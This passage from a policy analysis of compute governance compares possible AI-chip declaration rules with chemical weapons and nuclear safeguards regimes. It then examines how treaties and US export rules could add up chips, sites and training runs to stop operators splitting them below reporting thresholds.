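Each state would also report its national total of AI chips across all three tiers, with imports and exports by country. The chemical totals mainly cover the year's production and trade, but chips last for years, so the chip total would also have to include existing stock. Governments could compile it from sales and customs records without asking every small owner to file.

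Suppose a country has two sites with 60,000 H100-equivalents each, five with 4,000 each, twelve with 1,500 each, and another 30,000 spread over small sites. It would file two detailed declarations, 17 short ones and a national total of 188,000. Inspectors could subtract the 158,000 at declared sites and see that 30,000 were in the bottom tier. If the government had another cluster of 20,000 and left it off the site list but included it in the total, the bottom tier would appear to hold 50,000. If it left the cluster out of both, its total would fall short of what manufacturers and exporters reported.

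This check needs exact numbers. Suppose the state reported only a range for each middle-tier site, as states do for Schedule 3 sites, and the ranges were 1,000 to 3,000 and 3,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. The 17 sites could then hold anywhere from 27,000 to 86,000 in total. The bottom tier could hold anywhere from zero to 41,000, so the check could miss a large hidden cluster. It would be better to give inspectors the exact count and other governments only the range.

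The rule for training runs covers cases that the size limits miss, because a bottom-tier site could carry out a run that belongs in the top tier. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, 10,000 H100-equivalents can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 12 days, and 1,000 can do so in about four months. The state would have to declare such a run, but inspectors would have no routine access to the site if the state had kept it in the bottom tier. The scheme therefore suits a treaty meant to make frontier development visible, but not one that bans runs at 10²⁴ FLOP.

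### How far chips resemble chemicals

AI chips and chemicals both have large civilian industries, so grading the duties makes sense for both. An AI cluster is closest to a factory in the fourth class, which a state declares because of what its equipment could produce. The convention's inspectors also have experience with equipment that can change purpose. They decide how often to visit a Schedule 2 site partly by how easily its owners could convert it to making toxic chemicals.

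The top tier is a less suitable model for AI. Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no commercial use, so the convention's heaviest duties fall on a few small facilities that hardly matter to the economy. States report less about a class of chemicals as its commercial importance grows. In AI, the largest clusters are both the main concern and the industry's most valuable property. A tiered compute agreement would therefore require the most detail from the companies with the most to lose from disclosure, and the chemical regime offers little evidence that they or their governments would accept this.

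A chemical is also the same molecule wherever it is made, so an inspector can detect an undeclared one, such as sarin, by taking a sample. An H100 that trained a banned model is physically the same as one that forecast the weather, and sampling the hardware afterwards would not tell them apart. Inspectors would need records made while the chips were running. An AI schedule can list kinds of hardware, but it can't list dangerous computations the way Schedule 1 lists dangerous molecules.

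Converting a chemical plant usually takes engineering work, whereas an operator can switch a cluster from inference to training in minutes. Annual declarations are too slow to track such switches. The OPCW prefers states to forecast the timing of Schedule 2 activity to within three months, but in that time a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete seven training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. The duty to report new activity five days before it begins would work better for compute, provided it applied to training runs as well as hardware.

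Trade figures would also work poorly for compute. The OPCW's voluntary guidelines define an import as the physical movement of a chemical into a country. Under that definition, a company that rents foreign chips over the internet imports nothing, so a national total would show how many chips are in a country but not how much computing its companies can use. A compute treaty that used similar totals could add a line for capacity rented to and from each foreign country, which cloud companies could supply from their billing records.

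## How do nuclear safeguards and trigger lists decide what is declared?

Chemical declarations start from a list of dangerous substances, whereas nuclear rules require a state to report nearly all its uranium, plutonium and thorium once the material reaches a certain stage of processing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then carries out checks, called safeguards, that none of it has gone into weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges all its members to accept safeguards except the five it recognises as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain.

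These accounting rules, which people often confuse with trigger lists, determine which of its own nuclear material a state reports. A trigger list names goods that exporting countries will sell only if the IAEA applies safeguards in the country that receives them. A steel reactor vessel is on the trigger list although it contains no uranium and never appears in a material account. An AI agreement could use both, with accounts for chips and a trigger list for the machines that make them.

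### Where full reporting begins

Most safeguards agreements are modeled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153. It leaves out mining and ore processing. Full reporting begins when uranium leaves the plant that made it pure enough for fuel or for enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs and most reactors need. From then on, the state must report every change in its stock within 30 days of the end of the month. Before that point, the state reports only imports and exports, unless the material is for a non-nuclear use such as ceramics, in which case it reports neither.

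This starting point spares inspectors from weighing millions of tonnes of rock, but comes before the steps that could lead to a bomb. A chip also becomes more useful with each step of production, and an agreement could begin full reporting at any of three stages.

The earliest possible starting point is the finished wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once. A standard wafer has room for roughly 60 processors of the H100's size, but some will not work, and nobody knows how many until they are tested. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 wafers and 80 percent of the 60,000 processors work. If it reports a success rate of 75 percent, it can hide 3,000 working processors by declaring them as scrap. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, these could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in four days once packaged and installed. Inspectors who started at the wafer would know about all 60,000 processors,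 but they would also have to check the scrap.

The next candidate is the packaged chip, which combines the processor with its memory. It has passed its tests, its performance is known, and it can carry a serial number. It is the closest match to uranium pure enough for fuel, because the buyer needs only servers, network links and power to use it.

The last candidate is the installed server. Only this option lets inspectors know where the computing takes place, but a state could keep any number of chips in a warehouse without reporting them and then install them in weeks.

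It therefore seems best to require declaration once a chip is packaged, and to add its location when it is installed. Factories could file a simpler report on wafers they ship abroad for packaging, much as states report shipments of unrefined uranium. The MIRI draft has no explicit starting point. Its register covers chips once they are in a large enough cluster, and the draft tracks other chips by requiring that transfers be announced.

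### Exemptions for small amounts

Under INFCIRC/153, a state can ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of material, up to a limit for the whole country. The limit is 10 tonnes for natural uranium, 20 tonnes for thorium and one kilogram for plutonium and enriched uranium together. Enriched uranium counts for less than its full weight:

- At 20 percent enrichment or more, the weight is multiplied by the enrichment.
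- Below 20 percent, it is multiplied by five times the square of the enrichment.

For uranium enriched to 5 percent, a typical level for reactor fuel, the multiplier is 5 × 0.05² = 0.0125, so 80 kilograms use up the one-kilogram allowance. The two formulas give the same result at exactly 20 percent, so keeping enrichment just below that threshold brings no advantage. If the owner wants to process or store exempt material together with safeguarded material, the exemption ends.

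The draft rules for compute, by contrast, exempt each cluster below a threshold, however many such clusters a country has. A national allowance would limit the exempt total. For example, a state might exempt up to 5,000 H100-equivalents in universities and small firms, and it would have to declare anything beyond that, even in small clusters. But the government would need to know who owns the exempt chips to add them up.

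States with very little nuclear material can also sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed procedures. The original 1974 version was open to any state that was below the exemption limits and had no material in a nuclear facility. Such a state did not have to send an initial report of its material or admit inspectors, according to a 2022 IAEA glossary, so the agency could do little to check that it qualified. In 2005 the IAEA's board called this a weakness and revised the text. States with the revised protocol must file an initial report and accept inspections, and they no longer qualify once they decide to build a nuclear facility. Each state had to agree to the change, and by June 2020, 63 states were using the revised version and 31 still had the old one, according to Japan's nuclear material control centre, 核物質管理センター (2022).

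Most countries have few AI chips, so a compute agreement could offer them a similar arrangement, with one national total and a yearly trade report. The nuclear experience suggests that it should include a right to visit from the start. The arrangement should also end when the government approves a large data centre, because a country with cheap electricity and almost no chips can acquire tens of thousands of them within a year or two.

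### A significant quantity of compute

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It includes an allowance for losses during manufacture:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
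| Uranium below 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural uranium) |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The IAEA uses these figures to plan inspections, which should be thorough and frequent enough to detect the loss of one significant quantity. The figures do not determine what a state declares. States report plutonium in grams, so a declaration can concern an amount thousands of times smaller than a significant quantity.

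The form of the material also affects how quickly inspectors need to detect a loss. The IAEA estimates that a state with the necessary factories would need 7 to 10 days to make bomb components from plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months from plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months from low-enriched uranium.

A significant quantity of compute would be the amount used by the smallest training run that might produce a dangerous model. The MIRI draft's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP is the closest existing proposal to such a quantity, although it includes a safety margin.

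At the speed the draft assumes, about 130 H100s can reach that total in 90 days, but a 30-day run would take 390. So no single number of chips corresponds to 8 kilograms of plutonium. Unlike plutonium in a bomb, the chips can also be reused, and 130 H100s can complete four such 90-day runs in a year. Inspectors would therefore have to account for both the chips and how they were used each week.

The analogy with conversion times could still help to set reporting intervals. Chips in a working cluster can begin a banned run within minutes, so they need continuous or near-continuous monitoring. Chips in sealed crates would first take weeks to install, so a monthly check of the seals might be enough.

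The larger difficulty is that an equivalent quantity for AI compute would shrink. The plutonium needed for a chain reaction depends on properties of the atom. Designers can reduce it somewhat, for example by compressing the metal more, but they soon reach physical limits. The US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms instead of the IAEA's 8 because it makes different assumptions about the adversary, according to *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025). But that is only a factor of two, and the IAEA's uranium figures have stayed the same since 1980, according to the physicist Edwin Lyman, whom Moore quotes.

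No comparable physical limit is known for the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability. The amount depends on the training method, and researchers keep finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by the ratio between the disputed plutonium figures in less than eight months.

Even a physical constant is hard to revise once inspections depend on it. Moore explains that if the IAEA halved its figure for plutonium, it would have to inspect about twice as often. That would be very costly for an agency short of money, so its members treat any change as a political matter. A significant quantity of compute that fell threefold every year would raise this problem every year. Drafters could follow the nuclear system and separate the rules for declaration from the figure that guides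 inspections. States would declare hardware under rules that seldom change, while the inspectorate would decide where to look using a lower figure that is revised more often.

### What triggers a trigger list?

The NPT forbids its members to supply certain equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA safeguards the material that will pass through it. The rule covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, but the treaty doesn't define that phrase. In 1971, a group of exporting countries now called the Zangger Committee began meeting to agree on which items the phrase covers. Their list became known as the trigger list because exporting an item on it triggers safeguards, according to a United Nations conference paper.

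The IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025) contains the current list, which 39 governments support, including the United States, Russia and China. The list covers a pump designed to circulate a nuclear reactor's coolant, but not an ordinary industrial pump. The word "prepared" extends the test to general-purpose equipment that someone has adapted for nuclear use. In 2025 the committee removed a type of infrared analyser used in making heavy water, a material for some reactors, because the analysers are not especially designed for that purpose. It also added equipment for three newer production processes that the old list did not cover.

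Suppliers can disregard small exports. The limits for exports to one country in a calendar year are 500 kilograms of natural uranium and 1 kilogram of graphite for reactors.

The Zangger rules require safeguards only on the material connected with the exported item. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an overlapping group of exporters, has stricter guidelines in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016). Its members should sell listed items to a state without nuclear weapons only if that state has accepted safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, present and future. Importing a single pump can therefore depend on declarations covering the whole country. For enrichment plants, the guidelines also require the buyer to be in full compliance with the NPT, and suppliers should avoid transferring the knowledge needed to copy the plant.

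The group keeps a separate list for dual-use goods, such as some machine tools, which have ordinary industrial uses but could make a major contribution to a bomb or to unsafeguarded nuclear work. Governments decide case by case whether to license these exports. They do not require safeguards at a car factory that buys a machine tool, since the factory has no nuclear material to inspect.

A trigger list for AI would probably start with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. A rule like the Zangger Committee's would let a country buy a machine if it declared every AI chip made with it. If the rule were like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's, the country would have to declare all its AI chips, including imported ones.

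The phrase "especially designed or prepared" is hard to apply to machines designed to make advanced chips, because most of those chips go into phones and computers. "Especially designed for AI" would exclude the machines, while "especially designed for advanced chips" would bring a large part of the electronics industry under the rule. High-bandwidth memory and the equipment for joining it to processors are closer to being used only for AI. Older lithography machines resemble dual-use goods, because factories use them mainly for ordinary chips but can also make AI chips with them, more slowly and at a higher cost.

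A trigger list also depends on buyers who cannot make the equipment themselves. It would not cover machines that countries already own or those that a state builds for itself, as China is trying to do. The United States and its allies have mostly used their control of this equipment to withhold it from China. A trigger list would instead offer it in return for declarations, and suppliers might refuse that exchange if they fear that China would use the machines to overtake them.

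Exporters can adopt a list without a treaty. Each Zangger Committee member interprets the rules with some discretion and applies them through its own laws. The few countries that supply advanced chip-making equipment could do the same, but they would first need an inspectorate to receive the declarations. Nuclear exporters could rely on the IAEA, which had existed since 1957.

### What the Additional Protocol added

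Until the 1990s, inspectors concentrated on material that states had declared. The discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq, followed by events in North Korea, showed the IAEA that it also had to look for what states had left out. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997), known as the Additional Protocol or INFCIRC/540, extends declarations to activities that involve no nuclear material. States that accept it report most of this information within 180 days and update it every May.

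Some additions cover material that the IAEA had exempted, or stages before the starting point, such as the capacity of uranium mines. Others nearly merge the two devices. One annex names 15 activities, mostly the manufacture of specialised equipment such as centrifuge rotor tubes, and the state must report where they take place and on what scale. A second annex lists equipment, much as the trigger list does, and the state reports exports of these items every quarter. The same kind of part can therefore trigger conditions on a sale under one set of rules and have to be declared under the other.

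An AI agreement could borrow most of these items:

| Declared under the Additional Protocol | Possible AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of uranium mines and ore plants | Capacity of factories that can make AI chips | The same lines make other chips |
| Manufacture of listed equipment | Makers of high-bandwidth memory, chip-packaging equipment and fast network switches | Products change every year or two |
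| Use and contents of each building on a site | Map of each data centre site | Security of the site |
| Exports of listed equipment | Exports of AI chips and chip-making machines | Resale through third countries |
| Ten-year plans for nuclear development | Planned data centres and their power connections | Companies often change plans |
| Research without nuclear material | Research on training methods that uses little computing | Almost all AI research might qualify |

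The plans may be the easiest to obtain, because local records already contain much of the information. A large data centre needs land, permits and a grid connection long before any chips arrive.

Research is the hardest part of the nuclear approach to apply to AI. The Additional Protocol requires states to declare research on specific stages of the nuclear fuel cycle, such as enrichment, and leaves out basic science. AI research has no such stages, and a new way to train models may begin as an ordinary mathematics paper. The protocol also places its full duty only on research that the government funds, authorises or controls. For other research, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report it, and only for enrichment, reprocessing and some waste treatment. This makes sense where governments do most of the sensitive work. In AI, private companies do much of it, so the same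 wording would leave out many of the people whose discoveries reduce how much compute AI needs.

The protocol gives the IAEA more information and lets its inspectors visit places beyond the usual nuclear sites, normally with at least 24 hours' notice. But they may not check that information "mechanistically or systematically". An AI inspectorate with a few hundred staff would also have to be selective about what it checks.

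### Would military data centres be declared?

Comprehensive safeguards apply to "all peaceful nuclear activities". A state without nuclear weapons may still use nuclear material for a military purpose that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid, such as powering a submarine. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 lets the state remove the material from safeguards during that use. The state must promise not to make a bomb with the material, agree with the IAEA on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply, and keep the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition. The IAEA does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

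The five nuclear-weapon states have much more freedom over what they declare. Each has volunteered a list of civilian material or facilities, and the IAEA selects some of them to inspect. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, for 2024, the agency could conclude only that material in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allow. The five states also choose which parts of the Additional Protocol to accept. Britain's version, as published by the UK government, covers nuclear research only if it has some connection with a state without nuclear weapons.

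Nuclear safeguards are an awkward precedent for AI because the United States and China, whose declarations would matter most in a compute agreement, are both exempt from the full requirements. Neither has ever had to give the IAEA a complete account of its nuclear material.

Leaving out military data centres altogether would make the agreement easy to avoid. A military cluster can train the same models as a commercial one. A government could transfer a company's cluster to its defence ministry or let the company train on a military one.

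An arrangement like paragraph 14 would at least tell other states how much compute had been declared for military use. A state might tell the inspectorate that 20,000 H100-equivalents were in military use and promise that none would carry out a banned run. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about six days, and no outsider could tell whether they had. The IAEA has a chance of noticing diverted nuclear material because it is missing when the rest returns to civilian use. That check would not work for compute, because a military cluster can train a model and send a copy of the weights to a civilian company without any chips going missing.

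Inspectors could instead visit military sites under restrictions. The Additional Protocol allows "managed access", which lets the host hide sensitive information as long as inspectors can still do enough to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there. At a data centre, they might count covered racks and read a power meter at the boundary without seeing any software. This would show how much hardware was there and roughly how heavily it was used, but not whether it was training a language model or simulating a warhead. Armed forces that use AI for intelligence or targeting would probably resist the full physical access in the MIRI draft more than any other part of it.

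A compromise might require states to include military chips in their national totals but let them keep the sites secret. This is another reason to begin reporting at the factory, once the chip is packaged. Other states would then know how many chips had gone to military use and could decide whether the number was small enough to accept. If reporting began only at the installed server, chips that went straight from the factory to a military base would never enter the accounts.

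## How should split chips, sites and runs be added together?

A threshold applies to a total, so an agreement needs an aggregation rule that specifies what goes into that total. A company with 120 H100s may have to declare all of them or none, depending on whether its government counts by room, by building or by owner. Drafters need the rule mainly to prevent splitting, in which someone divides hardware or work into parts that each fall below a threshold. But it also affects the many owners who spread their chips across locations for ordinary business reasons.

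### Units for counting hardware

Suppose a firm has ten offices in ten towns, each with 12 H100s and each run by a separate subsidiary. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, one office would need about 2.7 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount at which the draft's ban on training begins. All ten together would need a little over three months if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster, which is optimistic. Suppose also that a cloud customer rents ten H100s from each of three providers, whose data centres hold thousands of chips.

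The table applies MIRI's cluster threshold, more than 16 H100-equivalents, to both. For the customer, it counts only the rented chips. The providers would have to declare their large data centres anyway, but those declarations would not name the customer or show that it was also renting elsewhere.

| Unit | The firm | The cloud customer |
|---|---|---|
| Room | 12, not declared | 10, not declared |
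| Site | 12, not declared | 10, not declared |
| Linked sites | 120 and declared if the offices are networked, otherwise 12 | 30 and declared if the rented chips work together, otherwise 10 |
| Owner with affiliates | 120, declared | 0, because it owns no chips |
| Cloud customer | 0, because it rents no chips | 30, declared if someone combines the providers' records |
| Project | 120 and declared if all ten offices work on one project | 30 and declared if all the chips work on one project |
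| State | Part of the national total | Part of the total of each country where the chips are |

Rooms and sites are the easiest units to inspect, and chemical inspectors count by plant site. But chips in different towns can share a task over a cable, and companies increasingly use them this way. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Tom's Hardware) reports that operators link data centres because a single one may lack the power, cooling or space they need, and that Google intends to treat a whole campus as one system. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that presents two data centres 83 kilometres apart as one cluster. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 were both trained across several data centres.

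Counting linked sites together fits this practice better, but nearly every company connects its offices somehow, so a loose definition of "linked" would count all of a company's sites together. To apply a strict definition, inspectors would need to know how the owner has set up its network and software, and the owner can change that setup in an afternoon.

Ownership changes more slowly and leaves records in company registers, but an ownership rule still has to specify which affiliates count. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *BIS's 50% Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains a US export rule that extends the restrictions on certain blacklisted companies to any foreign company at least half owned by one or more of them, directly or indirectly. Two blacklisted companies with 25 percent each are enough. The United States suspended this rule on 10 November 2025 under a trade deal with China. If the invented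 firm owned 49 percent of each subsidiary, this test would treat its ten offices as separate. A treaty could avoid that by also counting companies the firm controls in practice. California's SB 53 uses control to decide which affiliates' revenue is added to a developer's.

An ownership rule does not cover people who rent. To count the customer's 30 chips, somebody has to combine the records of three competing providers, who treat their customer lists as trade secrets. A rental rule also has to measure time. Renting 10 chips for 90 days and renting 300 chips for three days both come to 21,600 chip-hours, but a limit of 16 chips covers only the second rental.

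Counting by project best fits the subject of a treaty on AI development, since it includes every chip that contributes to one model, whoever owns it. However, the developer decides what counts as a project and could declare one as two. National totals avoid disputes over project boundaries because they include every chip, but they do not show which chips could work together. If the firm's offices were in ten countries, each government would see only 12 of its chips.

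An agreement can use more than one unit. Owners could declare their chips by corporate group and list each site, while providers report large customers separately. Some chips would then appear in two reports, which helps inspectors as long as both reports identify the data centre.

### Anti-splitting clauses in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues define a cluster by location, links and joint use, so their draft treats the firm's offices as separate unless the firm networks them. They add several clauses against splitting:

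- States may not disaggregate, conceal or reassign chips to avoid the duty to declare them, or so that a covered cluster no longer counts as one.
- Small stocks may stay outside declared facilities only if nobody combines them into a covered cluster, rotates them among sites "to defeat monitoring", or uses them for banned training.
- States must make reasonable efforts to monitor the sale and aggregation of chips.
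- States may not keep AI chips in so many places that monitoring all of them becomes infeasible, and the technical body can order them to consolidate further.

The ban on disaggregation applies most clearly to a cluster that already exists. If the firm had 120 chips in one building and moved them to ten offices after its government signed, the government would have to stop it. But if it had bought 12 chips for each office from the start, there would be nothing to disaggregate, and only the clauses on networking and sales would help.

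Rotation is a problem because inspectors see a site only on the day they visit, so chips that move between visits may never be counted. The wording allows moves for other reasons, such as repairs, so inspectors would have to show why someone moved the chips. Scher and colleagues partly avoid the need to prove a motive by requiring advance notice and approval for every transfer. Except in an emergency, an unannounced move breaks the agreement whatever its purpose.

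Sales monitoring works only if someone adds up the sales to related buyers. If ten subsidiaries of one company each order 12 chips, they look like ten small customers until the seller or the government identifies their parent company. The draft does not require sellers to identify it.

The clause on too many locations is the most useful of the four, because the technical body can demand consolidation without proving intent to evade. But it doesn't specify how many locations are too many, and it is unclear whether it applies to small exempt stocks as well as declared clusters.

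A separate article on manufacturing could eventually make small stocks less important. It requires monitoring of all new AI chips until they reach a declared cluster. Read literally, new chips could never go to an office with only 12 chips. Scher and colleagues write that AI chips typically last a few years, so exempt stocks would shrink as the old chips wore out.

The draft's memory limit also helps, because an office with 12 H200s would have a covered cluster by itself, while one with 12 H100s would not. In the MIRI paper *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) warns that developers may arrange dispersed hardware to avoid registration, and recommends both memory and compute thresholds for clusters, plus chip tracking and other checks.

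### Country, installation and headquarters

US officials have tried several of these units in less than two years. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped totals for countries and companies. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* lists the limits for countries in the middle of the rule's three tiers. A buyer there could import up to 1,700 H100s without a licence. Companies without special US approval could buy up to 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 if their government reached an agreement with Washington. An approved company could get up to 320,000. The rule also limited where companies with "universal" approval could place their computing power, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

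Under the Diffusion Rule, licence-free purchases did not count toward the national limit. Thirty buyers with 1,700 licence-free chips each would have had 51,000 between them, more than the national limit. Nuclear safeguards avoid this problem because one allowance covers all the exempt material in a country. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so nobody knows how many buyers would have divided their orders.

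In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a worldwide licensing scheme based mainly on the size of each installation. Under a version seen by Reuters and reported in The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their government, and installations of up to 200,000 could have required visits by US officials. The unit apparently changed for the top class, which Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware* describes as clusters of 200,000 Nvidia GB300 chips "operated by a single company within one country". A company with three campuses of 90,000 chips would be in that class only if officials added its campuses together. The department withdrew the draft in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, so it never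 had to decide whether to add them.

The draft would have exempted some installations of fewer than 1,000 chips, but only if the exporter monitored them and the buyer agreed to use software that prevented the chips from joining others in a cluster. Officials would then not need to ask why a buyer had divided its chips, because the separate groups could not be combined. A treaty could exempt small sites on the same terms, but the software would have to resist tampering by the machines' owners, who might have help from their government.

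The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 counts computing power by customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers "direct or indirect access" to large amounts of computing power for any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. Access through an intermediary now counts, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that customers who train models for a restricted company count too.

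The limit of 12 million TPP applies to one data centre or to several "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese company rented 300 H100s from each of three competing providers, it would have 900 chips in total, or 14.2 million TPP. The providers' data centres would probably not fit this description, so the limit would apply to each group of 300 chips separately, and no group would reach it.

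It is also uncertain whose access counts towards the total at each data centre. Katten write of computing power supplied to "a" restricted company, Morrison Foerster write of "companies", and the bureau's introduction uses both the singular and the plural. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building. Their combined 12.7 million TPP exceeds the limit, but neither company exceeds it alone. Morrison Foerster advise companies to address the threshold and the method of adding up in their comments to the bureau, which are due by 19 January 2027.

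A headquarters rule would solve the problem of the firm with offices in ten countries, because its home state would report all 120 chips. Under a treaty, the countries where the chips are located could also report them. Inspectors would have to avoid counting the same chips twice, but they could compare the two reports. The United States can apply its rule abroad because the chips depend on American technology. Under a treaty, the home state would need the legal power to demand records from foreign subsidiaries, and some host countries might not let the subsidiaries comply.

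### Adding up training over a model's life

Training can also be split over time. A developer usually begins with pre-training, the long initial run on a very large dataset. It then fine-tunes the model on a smaller, more selective set of examples, and often applies reinforcement learning as well. Months later it may train the same model again to update or improve it. A treaty that applies its threshold to each stage separately will record less compute than one that adds the stages together.

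SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations applies to the combined compute of the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

The MIRI draft is less clear. Its definition of a training run includes pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it treats any training after pre-training as a run of its own, with a separate limit. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP and then updates it every month with another 3 × 10²². After seven months the total is

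8 × 10²³ + 7 × 3 × 10²² = 1.01 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

just above the draft's ban. No single run exceeds its own limit, and the article on training has no equivalent of the clauses against splitting hardware. Inspectors would still know about each of these updates, since runs above 10²² FLOP need approval, and they could refuse one. They would not necessarily know about a series of updates below that level.

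A cumulative rule closes this gap, but it requires developers to keep training records for as long as they keep improving a model. It also has to define when a new model begins. The simplest test is to carry over the old total whenever a developer starts from existing weights, and to reset the count to zero when it starts again from random weights. Under this test, a small monthly update can trigger a declaration, so a developer close to the threshold should have to give notice before crossing it.

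### When someone else modifies the model

Many developers publish their models' weights, and other companies then modify them. Under the European Commission's one-third rule, anyone modifying a model who cannot determine or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for models in the EU's highest-risk class and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models.

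This spares the thousands of people who make small changes, but it does not limit how much training a model accumulates as it passes from one company to another. If each company adds just under a third of the total it inherits, the total grows by a factor of almost 4/3 each time. A model trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would reach

3.3 × 10²⁴ × (4/3)⁴ ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

after four such modifications, although no company in the chain would have met the one-third test. SB 53 has a similar gap, because it applies only to a developer who has used, or intends to use, at least 10²⁶ operations itself.

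Drafters could close both gaps by making each modifier inherit the full total, but then a student who fine-tuned a very large published model for an afternoon would have to declare it. A better rule would require a declaration only when the inherited total exceeds the threshold and the modifier adds more than a fixed amount. The MIRI draft bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP, and an agreement that only requires declarations could use the same number as its fixed amount. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic would need more than two months to reach it, so hobbyists would seldom have to declare anything.

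### Merged, distilled and jointly trained models

Developers can also merge finished models, most simply by averaging the weights of two versions of the same original, which takes very little computing. Suppose the original took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and two teams each fine-tuned a copy with another 5 × 10²³. Adding the two versions' totals gives 1.3 × 10²⁵, above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, but counts the original twice. Counting each operation once gives 7 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. A treaty should count each operation once, and declarations would then have to name the models that went into a merger so that inspectors could find the shared original.

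Distillation is harder, because the smaller model learns from the larger one's answers instead of inheriting its weights. Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP teaches a smaller one, whose own training takes 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission lets the developer leave out the larger model's training, so the total is far below what it would take to reproduce the smaller model from scratch. If developers had to include it, a model small enough to run on a phone could count as one of the largest in the world, and so could every other model taught by the same larger model.

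Neither figure measures the smaller model's abilities well. Declaring the smaller model's own total and naming its parent would be more informative, with a lower reporting threshold for models whose parents exceed the main threshold. That would not work if the parent's owner did not know about the distillation, for example when a competitor collected answers through an ordinary customer account. The competitor would know which model it had copied, but might have to estimate the compute used to train it, and would be reluctant to admit the copying.

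Each participant in a joint training run should declare the total compute for the whole run as well as its own share. Otherwise, if companies in two countries each contribute 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to one model, each government may see a run below 10²⁵ FLOP, although the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵. A common reference number would let the inspectorate recognise the two reports as one run.

Some projects may have no central organiser to obtain such a number. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, in which volunteers or companies contribute chips without a central coordinator. As of mid-2025 nobody had run a fully decentralised project, but start-ups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents. The coordinator is the obvious party to report distributed training. For decentralised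 training, a treaty would need someone else to report, such as the people who publish the training software or start the run. These people may lack a complete list of contributors, and they may live in countries that have not joined the treaty.

### Compute structuring

Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for dividing a training run into smaller workloads on different cloud providers to avoid government oversight. Better training methods have made this more feasible, though Kryś and colleagues are uncertain how likely anyone is to try it. A provider might detect it from the traffic its customer exchanges with other sites, but detection will be difficult unless providers share information. Kryś and colleagues consider progress on customer checks and workload monitoring too slow given the risk.

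The term comes from banking. US banks must report cash transactions over $10,000 to the government. A bank adds together cash deposits made on the same business day if it knows they are by or for the same person. Two such deposits of $6,000 at different branches therefore trigger a report, whatever the customer's reasons for splitting the money.

Federal law separately makes it a crime to divide transactions to avoid the report, even if the money is legal and the person uses several banks. Someone who deposits $9,500 on Monday and again on Tuesday will not trigger the automatic report, and a shopkeeper may do this every week with ordinary takings. Prosecutors therefore have to show that the customer meant to avoid the report. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that they also had to prove the customer knew splitting was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement later that year. Banks must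 also report transactions of $5,000 or more that they suspect were designed to evade the rules.

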